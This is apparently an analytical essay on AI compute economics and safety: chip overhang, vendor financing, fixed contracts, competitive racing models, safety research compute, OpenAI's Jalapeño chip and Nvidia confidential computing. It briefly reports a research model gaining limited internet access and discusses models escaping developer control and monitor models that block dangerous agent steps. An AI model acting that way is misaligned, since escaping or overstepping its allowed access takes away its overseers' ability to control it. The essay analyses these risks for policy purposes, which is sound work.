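Altman's argument starts from the fact that chips get cheaper and more plentiful every year, whether or not anybody knows how to build AGI with them. If researchers discover how to build it while chips are scarce, they can run the system only on the hardware they have, and they have to wait for factories to make more chips before they can improve it by adding compute. The wait gives them time to study the system and fix its faults.

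Now suppose they make the same discovery ten years later, when the world has far more chips. A developer could quickly gather enough of them to make the system much more capable, and researchers would have little time to learn from the weaker version. Making the discovery early would therefore be safer.

Ho and colleagues estimate that doubling training compute is equivalent to two and a half months of progress at the frontier. By that estimate, a developer that increased its compute 32-fold would gain slightly more than a year of progress at once.

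Lovely objects that this argument only works while chips are scarce, and that Altman was trying to end the scarcity. More chips would bring AGI closer and leave it more hardware to expand into once it arrived. The public would get the earlier AGI without the slower takeoff that was supposed to make it safer. The objection applies to the 2025 contracts as well as the chip factories, at least where a contract leads manufacturers to make chips they would not have made otherwise.

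In an online debate about Lovely's article, Altman's defenders replied that an overhang consists of unused chips. They argued that if developers use every new chip as soon as they get it, capability grows steadily and developers can notice problems along the way. This is a reasonable point while demand exceeds supply. But chips that serve customers are also part of the overhang, because a developer can quickly switch them to training. A developer that uses a tenth of its chips for its largest training run could make the next run ten times bigger without buying any more, though it would lose revenue by taking chips away from customers.

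Another reply was that engineers design AI chips for existing models, so the chips might run a radically new kind of AI badly. That would limit the jump in capability from a surprising discovery. This gives little reassurance if the next big advance improves on existing models, which the chips run well. New factories could also make whatever chips a new method needed.

A third defence is that if people already use capable AI widely, for example to find and fix flaws in software, the first dangerous system will find fewer weaknesses to exploit. This argument does not depend on overhang. It supports having more chips that serve customers, and its strength depends on whether defenders or attackers get more out of them.

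Lovely's side had a good answer to the general claim that faster progress means a slower takeoff. If all the technical progress of the next century happened tonight, the takeoff would be extremely fast. Faster progress can slow the takeoff only if something else stays scarce and holds AI back. In Altman's essay, that scarce resource was chips, so Lovely is right that making many more of them undermines the argument. Altman may have had other reasons for wanting chips, such as a belief that OpenAI would use them more carefully than its rivals, but those reasons need their own evidence.

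The objection does not defeat another version of the overhang argument. If developers stop training new models while factories keep making chips, they will have more compute when they start again and can catch up quickly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes this effect in a model of the period between AI that automates the engineering of AI systems and AI that outperforms top human experts. In the model, compute doubles every six months whatever the developer does. A developer that puts half its compute into capabilities research gets through the period in 18 months. Halving that share to a quarter adds just over four months, for a total of 22.1.

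Long-term contracts make the overhang larger, since chips keep arriving while a developer waits. The overhang makes slowing down less effective, but the extra months can still be worth having because safety research continues. Gan assumes that a year of this research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

### How suppliers finance their customers

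In vendor financing, a chip maker or cloud company funds the customer that buys its products, as a car maker does when it lends people the money to buy its cars.

AMD pays OpenAI in shares for buying its chips. When the companies announced their agreement in October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the first part when it installs the first gigawatt of AMD chips, and the rest as its purchases rise to six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last of which is $600. At that price the whole warrant would be worth $96 billion, or an average of $16 billion per gigawatt.

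AMD spends no cash on the warrant. Its other shareholders bear the cost because their share of the company shrinks, and they gain overall only if the agreement raises AMD's value by more than about 10%. OpenAI in effect gets a discount on its chips, and the discount grows if investors think AMD will sell many more. The warrant rewards OpenAI equally for each gigawatt of chips it buys, whether it uses them for safety research or to train a stronger model.

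Dina reports that AMD's venture capital arm has also invested in TensorWave, which runs only AMD hardware and will reserve its 457 megawatts for OpenAI. AMD is therefore helping to fund both the company that buys the chips and the company that rents them.

Nvidia's original plan was similar but used cash. Nvidia would have invested up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed 10 GW of Nvidia systems, or about $10 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia would have received orders and a share of OpenAI's future profits.

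Nvidia did invest $30 billion in OpenAI, but the net cost may have been much lower. In the six months to July 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $177.8 billion and product costs of $44.5 billion, a gross margin of 75% (Nvidia, 2026). At that margin, if OpenAI and its cloud suppliers spent the whole $30 billion on Nvidia's products, Nvidia would earn $22.5 billion in gross profit, reducing the net cost of its shares to $7.5 billion.

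But that calculation assumes Nvidia could not have sold the chips to someone else. While chips are scarce, it probably could have, and the investment then mostly affects who gets them (displacement). In that case, Nvidia would gain by keeping a large customer that might otherwise buy more from AMD, Broadcom or Google. Nvidia has made many such investments. It spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies during those six months, up from $1.2 billion in the same period a year earlier.

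Nvidia's support for the Ohio campus is a guarantee, so it may never pay anything. SB Energy will build and own the data centres, and OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) explains that Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must first try to find another tenant at the same price, and then try to sell the data centres. Nvidia covers any remaining shortfall, up to $105 billion. OpenAI must repay Nvidia, but Nvidia would recover little if OpenAI were insolvent.

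In return, Nvidia will be the only chip supplier for the first 4.25 GW and will get a stake in SB Energy. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, puts that investment at $1.5 billion. The guarantee should also help SB Energy borrow, since its lenders would lose less if OpenAI failed. If the campus would otherwise have been smaller or built later, the guarantee has increased the supply of compute.

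These ties give Nvidia some reason to want OpenAI to be careful. A disaster that bankrupted OpenAI could make Nvidia's shares in OpenAI worthless and trigger the guarantee. In the test for safety features, Nvidia's own avoidable loss, *a*, is therefore larger than if OpenAI were an ordinary customer. But Nvidia also loses if OpenAI grows slowly and orders fewer chips, so its investment gives it much more reason to prevent accidents that threaten OpenAI's survival than to support a long delay for the sake of the public.

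Anthropic's suppliers fund it too. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic and supply it with computing. They design their own chips, so Anthropic's growth helps them compete with Nvidia as well as fill their data centres. Parekh estimates that roughly $400 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on Google's TPUs.

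The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in November 2026 and warned that stress in one area was more likely to spread to others, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). A financial crisis could also affect AI safety. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle, Nvidia and their lenders might all lose money at once, and they would want to rent or sell the chips quickly to whoever would take them. An AI developer short of cash might also cut research that earns no money, including much of its safety research. But a crisis would also slow the construction of new data centres, which people who worry about fast progress would consider a benefit.

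### Do fixed payments make a model harder to delay?

Critics of these contracts sometimes argue that a developer with huge bills can't afford to delay a model, even if it finds a safety problem. PitchBook makes the financial part of this argument, saying that OpenAI's commitments "do not flex downward" while its revenue can fall.

The cost of delaying a model excludes any bill the developer owes either way. Suppose a developer owes $3 billion a month for compute and expects a new model to add $1 billion a month to its profit. Delaying the model by a month costs it $1 billion, because it owes the $3 billion whether or not it delays.

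Fixed payments can still matter in two ways. First, the developer can't save money by giving up chips while it waits. If it could return half of them for the month, it would save $1.5 billion, enough to cover the profit lost to the delay. Second, the developer may run out of cash. If it earns only $2 billion a month and owes $3 billion, it has to raise $1 billion every month from investors. They may be counting on the next model, so a delay that worries them could cost the developer far more than the lost profit.

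OpenAI is closer to the second situation each year. In April 2026, PitchBook estimated its revenue at roughly $2 billion a month. In another note, PitchBook (2026) put OpenAI's committed compute spending at $15 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2027 and $80 billion in 2028, which is more than the company's projected revenue for that year. These figures are hard to reconcile with the Oracle contract, which alone is supposed to cost $60 billion in 2027. If Oracle's data centres open late, the payments may start late too. But in both sets of figures, OpenAI's bills grow very quickly after 2026.

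OpenAI can partly cancel $42 billion of its contracts, but AIStockWire found no public information on whether it can cancel the other $688 billion. Anthropic has disclosed more because it had to describe its contracts in filings for a share sale. It can't cancel $442 billion of them in the ordinary course of business, including agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft that require it to pay a minimum amount whether or not it uses the compute. Anthropic can end those agreements if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, but a decision to delay a model for safety would not count as a breach by the supplier.

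Fixed payments discourage withholding a finished model more than they discourage pausing training. A developer that pauses training can use the same chips to serve customers, if there is enough demand, and earn some of the money it owes. If it withholds a finished model, it loses the revenue that model would have brought in.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. At PitchBook's figure of $15 billion for the year, 11 days of committed compute cost about $450 million, and only some of that compute would have been used for the paused projects. OpenAI's contracts did not prevent it from accepting a cost of that size.

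The pause is poor evidence of whether OpenAI would accept a longer delay. At the 2028 figure of $80 billion a year, 11 days of compute would cost $2.4 billion and six months would cost $40 billion. OpenAI also had its own strong reasons to stop, since a model that escapes onto the internet could damage its systems and reputation. A better test would be a delay of several months, after the larger bills begin, to prevent harm mostly to other people.

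### Competition between AI developers

Competition might also pressure a developer to hurry, even one with no bills to pay. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models several firms competing to reach AGI first. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe but delays AGI. A catastrophe harms every firm, including those that stayed out of the race.

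In this model, splitting the same total resources among more firms makes AGI arrive sooner and makes it more dangerous, because each firm moves resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it had dropped out, so it might as well stay in the race and try to win.

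The more firms compete, the less reason each has to avoid risking a catastrophe. Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth $1 trillion. One of them can move chips from safety to speed, which raises its chance of winning by two percentage points and the chance of a catastrophe by one. The better chance of winning is worth $20 billion. A catastrophe would cost the firm its expected half of the prize, so the added danger costs it $5 billion. With ten firms, each expects only a tenth of the prize, and the same danger costs the firm $1 billion.

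In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but it can also lower the risk of a catastrophe when AGI arrives. The effect on risk depends on the same critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can leave them room to spend more on safety, so the contracts of OpenAI and Anthropic might make AGI safer even as they bring it closer. When many firms compete, extra resources have the opposite effect on safety. Vendor financing may help to increase the number of competing firms, because a chip maker gains from having more customers at the frontier.

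An earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), studies players who each choose how far to push an activity that kills everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and additional ones make the players less reckless. Polborn thus reached opposite conclusions about entry from different assumptions about the danger, which is a good reason not to base competition policy on either model alone.

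A larger prize makes racing more attractive when it grows relative to everything else that a catastrophe would destroy. In the example with two firms, doubling the prize doubles both the gain from speed and the loss from a catastrophe, so the decision stays the same. But firms have other things to lose, such as their existing business and the lives of their owners. If these are worth $3 trillion to each firm, the added danger costs it $35 billion instead of $5 billion, and it holds back. If the prize then grows to $4 trillion, the gain rises to $80 billion and the loss only to $50 billion, so the firm races.

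Gan tries to measure how much of the firms' haste comes from competing for the prize and how much from each firm bearing only part of the danger it creates. Three racing firms would get through the dangerous period in 18 months. A common limit on research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would extend it to 69 months and cut the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Removing the contest alone would close more than 90% of the gap between these two outcomes, or 69% if the probability of a catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

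These percentages depend on the order in which Gan removes the two causes. When he averages over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the first case and 44% in the second. He takes the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the contest's strength so that the firms choose to put half their compute into capabilities research. The model therefore illustrates how competition could produce a race, but it isn't independent evidence that competition is the main cause of the existing one.

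In another model, from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the winner takes everything, and the shared catastrophe does not affect when each competitor moves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can do better without any government involvement. Two equally advanced firms both pause if their AI is only slightly more capable than safety research can handle, but they race if it is far more capable.

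One developer's restraint can help if its rivals respond. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that convincingly commits to caution should lead others to slow down. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, and the benefit is much smaller than under a rule that binds everyone. Long-term contracts may make such a commitment less credible, since competitors can see that the firm is still paying for the chips it would need to race.

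### Compute for safety research

More compute could make AI safer if developers gave enough of it to safety research. In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years.

The team never got the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power, according to six people interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more GPUs, although its usage had never come close to 20%. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and one disagreed with the others about when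 the trouble began, but Leike's public account supports their central claim.

The promise was also vague. One of the sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. It covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would have become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be about 2% of the total after two years and less than 1% after three. OpenAI could have kept the promise in full without giving safety research any compute from its 2025 contracts.

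Recent estimates of the share of compute used for safety are mostly assumptions. In an illustrative split, Larsen and Dean assign 4% of an AI developer's compute to a category that includes safety research and other work, and Gan assumes 5% for safety. Based on PitchBook's figures for OpenAI, a constant 5% share would be worth $750 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2028, so safety researchers would have far more chips without any increase in their share.

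Whether that is enough depends on what limits their work. The amount of compute matters most if they mainly need to run experiments on the newest models, but the share matters more if they have to keep up with the people who make those models more capable. Gan assumes that half of the normal progress in safety needs no dedicated compute and that the rest has diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, raising every firm's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, a much smaller improvement than the common limit on research achieves. A researcher who thinks a shortage of chips is the main limit on safety work would expect a larger benefit.

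Altman wrote in a 2023 essay that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. A developer that gives safety research the same small share of every new computing contract would probably not meet this standard unless the research became more productive. To check, outsiders would need to know what share of the developer's compute goes to safety each year.

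## OpenAI's Jalapeño chip and the effects of cheaper computation

A developer can get more computation by renting more chips or by getting more work out of each dollar and watt. OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, is meant to do the second. OpenAI unveiled it in June 2026 and published the first test results in August.

### Why an AI developer designs its own chip

After training a model, a developer has to run it every time someone gives it a question or task. Engineers call this inference, and its total cost grows with every user.

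Part of that cost is Nvidia's profit. At a gross margin of 75%, a chip that costs Nvidia $10,000 to make sells for $40,000. A developer that designs its own chip pays a smaller margin to a partner such as Broadcom. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat* reports that Broadcom's chief, Hock Tan, said early samples of Jalapeño cut inference costs by about half compared with a typical AI GPU.

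Electricity may matter more than price. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) write in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI is short of power for its data centres, not money or floor space. Getting a new grid connection often takes longer than getting chips delivered. For a company short of power, a chip that does 1.7 times as much work per kilowatt is about as useful as 70% more power.

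A chip of its own also helps OpenAI bargain with Nvidia. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, explains that a choice of suppliers lets OpenAI "maintain pricing discipline as market conditions change". If a developer buys $20 billion of Nvidia chips a year and the threat to switch wins it a 5% discount, it saves $1 billion without replacing any chips. The threat is weaker for training because, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), OpenAI did not design Jalapeño to train models and still depends on Nvidia and others for that.

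These advantages don't guarantee success. Shan and colleagues note that Meta and Microsoft have worked on their own AI chips for much longer than OpenAI, and that neither programme has succeeded.

### Jalapeño's first results

OpenAI designed the Jalapeño chip, Broadcom prepared the design for manufacture and supplied the networking, and the electronics company Celestica helped with the boards and racks, according to OpenAI (2026). The chip can run any large language model, but OpenAI intends it for its own products, such as ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. Getting from the initial design to a final version ready to manufacture took only nine months, partly because OpenAI's models helped.

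OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the chip with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark. The tests used three models that anyone can download, with about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each request and about 1,000 in each answer.

| Model | Nvidia chip | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt: Jalapeño / Nvidia | Shortest delay for a full answer: Jalapeño / Nvidia |
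|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 / 44,960 | 1.03 s / 1.80 s |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 / 11,781 | 1.65 s / 5.99 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 / 11,862 | 1.56 s / 5.31 s |

Jalapeño therefore did between 1.5 and 1.9 times as much work per kilowatt. A chip can't reach its peak output and its shortest delay at once, because it does the most work when it handles many requests together and answers fastest when it handles few.

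OpenAI calculated the per-kilowatt figures from each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Per chip, the GB300 was faster on DeepSeek R1, processing about 16,500 tokens a second compared with about 13,700 for Jalapeño. Jalapeño's main advantage is therefore for a company that is short of power, while a company that could get only a fixed number of chips might prefer the GB300.

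OpenAI also published a far larger ratio. Jalapeño did 104 times as much work per kilowatt as the GB300 on DeepSeek R1 at 169 tokens a second, the GB300's fastest speed for a single user. The GB300 can serve hardly anyone else at that speed, so the ratio matters only for services that need very fast answers.

Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory and consider them easy. Each request was a single question, while AI agents work through many steps and must keep track of a long history. Shan and colleagues also think Nvidia's newer Rubin chip is a fairer comparison, since it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño and is already reaching customers. In their comparison, Jalapeño did more work per megawatt than Rubin but about the same amount per dollar.

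Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, helped Rubin somewhat in that comparison. Jalapeño did not use it. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports a similar test on DeepSeek R1, in which only the GB300 used speculative decoding. Jalapeño's advantage per kilowatt in that test shrank from 1.7 times to 1.5 times.

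The chip will have little effect on the public for a while. Shan and colleagues expect most of the planned production near the end of 2027. OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts, which is 1% of the 10 gigawatts in its agreement with Broadcom. A set of 128 chips with its host computers draws roughly 160 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts could run about 80,000 chips.

### The access effect and the performance effect

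*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper computation at scale. It adapts the distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applies it to training data.

In the model of Pilz and colleagues, a developer invests *i* dollars in training. The function *f_h* converts dollars into computing operations and improves as hardware gets cheaper. The function *f_a* converts operations into performance, *p*, and improves with better algorithms:

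*p* = *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*)).

Every efficiency improvement in either function has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that developers can get higher performance for the same budget.

Suppose efficiency doubles every year, and a capability costs $100 million to train today. After three years it will cost $12.5 million, which a much smaller company can afford. But a developer that still spends $100 million can then buy eight times as much computation as it could at the start. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, that eightfold increase puts the larger developer's new model about seven and a half months of progress ahead of the one the smaller company can now copy.

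Costs have sometimes fallen much faster than this. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

### Who meets a dangerous capability first

A new capability usually requires more computation than anyone has used before, so the largest spender tends to reach it first, whether the capability is useful or dangerous. Suppose it would cost $200 million today to train a model that can break into well-defended computer networks, and efficiency gains halve that cost every year. A developer with $100 million could train it in one year, a company with $25 million in three years, and a group with $1 million in nearly eight.

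If one developer spends *R* times as much as another, and efficiency doubles every *T* months, its head start is

*T* × log₂ *R*.

With four times the budget, the head start is 24 months if efficiency doubles every year. If efficiency instead rises sixfold a year, *T* is about 4.6 months and the head start shrinks to about nine months. Faster efficiency gains don't change the order of arrival, but they give everybody less time between the first arrival and the second.

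In practice the largest developers also lengthen their head start by raising their budgets faster than others and keeping their best algorithms secret. Pilz and colleagues add that custom chips can have the same effect, because the companies that design them get them first and at the lowest cost.

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is an exception. It took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Developers with small budgets could therefore train specialised biological models that are dangerous.

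The head start helps only if the developer notices the capability and warns people who can act on the information. Users sometimes discover what a model can do only after its release. The head start also ends if the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, or if someone steals them.

An effective defence also has to be possible. Software companies can fix the flaws that a strong model finds, but biological threats may be harder to counter. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model.

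The order in which developers reach a capability is much less reassuring when the risk is loss of control. If a model escapes its developer's control, that developer is probably the largest spender, and no smaller developer's mistake will have served as a warning. A head start helps mainly against misuse by those who reach the capability later.

### Chips kept in-house and chips sold widely

OpenAI has no plans to sell Jalapeño. Its head of hardware, Richard Ho, told Axios that the company needs the chips so badly that it can't imagine when it could sell them. But *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI has not ruled out selling the chip.

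Google once kept its TPUs in its own data centres too, though cloud customers could rent them. In October 2025, Anthropic agreed to use up to one million TPUs, in a deal that its *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services* describes as worth tens of billions of dollars. In April 2026, Google Cloud (2026) announced several more gigawatts of computing capacity for Anthropic from 2027, partly from TPUs that Broadcom would supply. Later that month, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that selected customers would get TPUs in their own data centres.

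The first of these deliveries took place between April and June. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that by October Google Cloud had more than 100 significant TPU customers and agreements to offer TPUs through Oracle and another infrastructure company, Crux AI. Google still keeps most TPUs to use itself or rent out. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) quotes Pichai saying that Google's first priority is "allocating what we need to compete at the frontier".

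Selling chips spreads capability faster. A buyer can train its own model, or download one such as Kimi K2.5 and run it without the safeguards a developer would apply. A cloud company can see who is renting its chips and cut them off, but it loses most of that control when the chips move into a customer's building.

Only the company that owns an in-house chip gets the performance effect. Others still benefit from cheaper answers, but only through that company's products, where it can screen requests and close accounts. Jalapeño should therefore concentrate the ability to build AI, even as more people use it.

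The TPU sales have so far spread capability less widely than one would expect from the number of customers. Anthropic's share alone runs to gigawatts, and Anthropic was already at the frontier. Such sales strengthen a competitor more than they help small developers. This eases concerns about misuse by thousands of unknown actors but adds to concerns about a race among a few large developers.

Even a chip that OpenAI keeps in-house affects the rest of the market. If OpenAI moves its users to Jalapeño and buys fewer Nvidia chips, others can buy the ones it would have bought. But Jalapeño needs TSMC's wafers and the newest high-bandwidth memory, both of which are scarce, so some of its production displaces other chips. While the shortages last, the gain in computation comes mostly from more work per watt rather than more chips.

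### How an inference chip helps with training

Jalapeño is also relevant to training. In reinforcement learning, a developer improves a model by having it attempt a task many times, scoring the attempts, and adjusting its parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. The model makes each attempt the same way it answers a customer, and only the adjustment needs the kind of computation that training chips are designed for. A developer can therefore generate the attempts on inference chips, send them to training chips for the adjustment, and copy the new parameters back to the inference chips.

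Suppose generating attempts takes 80% of the energy in a training run and adjusting the parameters takes 20%. If a new chip does 1.7 times as much work per kilowatt when generating attempts, the run needs 0.8/1.7 + 0.2, or about 67%, of the original energy. The same power supply could then support about 1.5 times as many runs.

Even if OpenAI never used Jalapeño for training, moving customers to the new chip would free GPUs for that purpose. OpenAI says it will continue to deploy Nvidia's chips for both training and serving customers. A rule that covered only chips designed for training would therefore miss part of a developer's training capacity.

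### Safety gains and costs

Developers can monitor a model with a second one that reads its work and blocks dangerous steps. They are more likely to keep the monitor if customers barely notice the delay, so speed matters as well as price. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and has to wait for a check before each one. If each check takes as long as the fastest full answer in the DeepSeek R1 test, monitoring adds ten minutes on the GB300 and less than three on Jalapeño.

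Cheaper computation also helps testers find rare failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a million attempts, a tester needs about three million attempts. At 10 cents each, that costs $300,000, and halving the price saves $150,000. The saving is small for a large developer but could matter a lot to an outside laboratory, if it has access to the cheaper chips.

Cheaper computation also helps defenders. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could protect people even when attackers have models as good as anyone's, by running more copies of their own models or running them faster. But attackers also benefit from efficiency, and Tucker and colleagues argue that the net effect on misuse depends partly on how quickly people adopt the defences.

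The most direct risk is that more copies of a model can run at once. With 1.7 times as much work per kilowatt, a data centre with enough power for 100,000 copies could run 170,000. Any fault the developer fails to notice would then have 70% more opportunities to do harm. OpenAI is unlikely to use the greater efficiency to run the same number of copies on less power. Friar expects it to make more uses worthwhile and so increase consumption, a pattern economists call the Jevons paradox.

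Regulators will also have to deal with more designs. Persuading Nvidia to add a safety feature could cover much of the market, but getting it into every AI chip would now also require persuading Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic has confirmed that it is looking to design chips too, and OpenAI is already working on Jalapeño's second and third generations. Simple measures of a chip's computing power can also mislead. Jalapeño performs 13.4 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 17.5 quadrillion on each of Rubin's main pieces of silicon, yet Jalapeño did more work per megawatt. However, a chip with a single owner is much easier to track than one that passes through resellers.

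### Who pays for the precautions?

OpenAI has reason to build an efficient chip even if it has no concern for outsiders, because the savings cover the cost. In the test for safety features, *v* + *a* already exceeds *c*. It is less clear whether anyone will pay for the precautions needed when computation gets cheaper, such as monitoring the additional copies.

Suppose for every million answers, a monitor costs $100 to run, customers will pay $30 for it, the developer avoids $40 of its own losses, and outsiders gain $200. The developer won't run the monitor, because its own benefit is only $70. Higher profits from the new chip don't change that decision, because the developer earns them either way. But if the chip also cuts the monitor's cost by a factor of 1.7, to about $59, running it becomes worthwhile for the developer.

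That result depends on OpenAI having spare capacity. While OpenAI has more demand than it can serve, a monitor costs it the revenue from the answers the monitor displaces, so a monitor that takes 5% of capacity costs 5% of revenue on an old or a new chip. That cost falls only when OpenAI can meet demand or competition lowers the price of answers.

Cheaper computation makes precautions that take time more expensive. Suppose a new model would bring in $1 billion a month and cost $600 million to run. Each month of delay costs its developer $400 million in lost profit. If a better chip halves the running cost, the same delay costs $700 million. The developer would then have more reason to release the model immediately and less reason to use its head start to give defenders months to prepare.

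Friar writes that growth funds OpenAI's investment in safety as well as in research and infrastructure, but she does not commit any particular share to safety. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments require the largest developers to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find. Such a rule would at least stop a developer from gaining an advantage by skipping the tests.

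## Nvidia's confidential computing, a security feature that customers buy

AI developers may skip a precaution if customers won't cover its cost and it doesn't save the developers enough money to cover it either. Customers do pay for one precaution, confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected part of a chip so that the company operating the machine can't read the data or the model. Nvidia brought the feature to GPUs in 2023 with the H100 and has kept it in the later Blackwell and Rubin generations.

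### From a hardware key to a running model

Encryption protects files in storage and messages travelling between computers, but a computer normally has to decrypt data before it can calculate with them. If a hospital runs a model on patient records in somebody else's data centre, for example, whoever controls the machine can copy the records, or the model itself, while the model runs. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (Nvidia) and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describe how it works on recent chips.

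1. During manufacture, each GPU gets a private signing key, fused into the silicon. No software can read the key, including the software of the machine that houses the GPU.
2. When the machine starts, its main processor (CPU) sets aside a protected area of memory for the hospital and encrypts it with keys that the operator's software never has. The GPU starts in a protected mode of its own and records which firmware, or built-in software, it has loaded.
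3. The CPU and the GPU encrypt everything they send each other. If the hospital rents several GPUs, they also encrypt the traffic among themselves.
4. The GPU signs a report on its identity and firmware with its private key, and the CPU signs a similar report on the software in the protected area. The hospital, or a service that it trusts, compares both reports with a list of approved versions. This step is attestation.
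5. If the reports match, the hospital's key server sends the keys that decrypt the model and the records into the protected area. Until then, the machine holds only encrypted files.

Attestation usually happens once, at the start, so it doesn't slow down later requests. It lets the hospital verify that the chip is a genuine Nvidia GPU in protected mode and see which software the machine loaded. It doesn't show whether that software has faults, and finding out where the machine is requires separate location verification. Nvidia also warns customers that the feature "does not certify a workload by itself".

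The operator can't read the questions, the answers or the model's weights. It can still measure how much electricity the machine uses and how much data goes in and out, and it can switch the machine off. The hospital no longer has to trust the operator with its data, but it does have to trust Nvidia and the maker of the CPU, because the whole check depends on their keys.

The protected area has grown with each generation. On Blackwell it can cover up to eight GPUs, and on Rubin it covers a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

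### What the protection costs

An early benchmark suggested that the feature slows the chip only slightly. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found that with the feature on, an H100 lost 6.9% of its speed on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none on one with 70 billion.

Newer results vary much more. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a rented H100 for Mozilla's Anonym and reported gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, measured against the slower, protected speed. The table gives these as shares of the normal speed, to match the other results. Asad and Grunseid tested the B200, a Blackwell chip, and Nvidia tested the newer B300.

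| Hardware | Model and task | Speed lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | Mistral-7B, answering 10 requests a second | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering 5 requests a second | 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, answering, with standard software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, answering, with adapted software | About 1%, at worst 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
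| 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200s | Training a model with 41 billion parameters | 12% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, answering | 1.0–7.5% | Nvidia |

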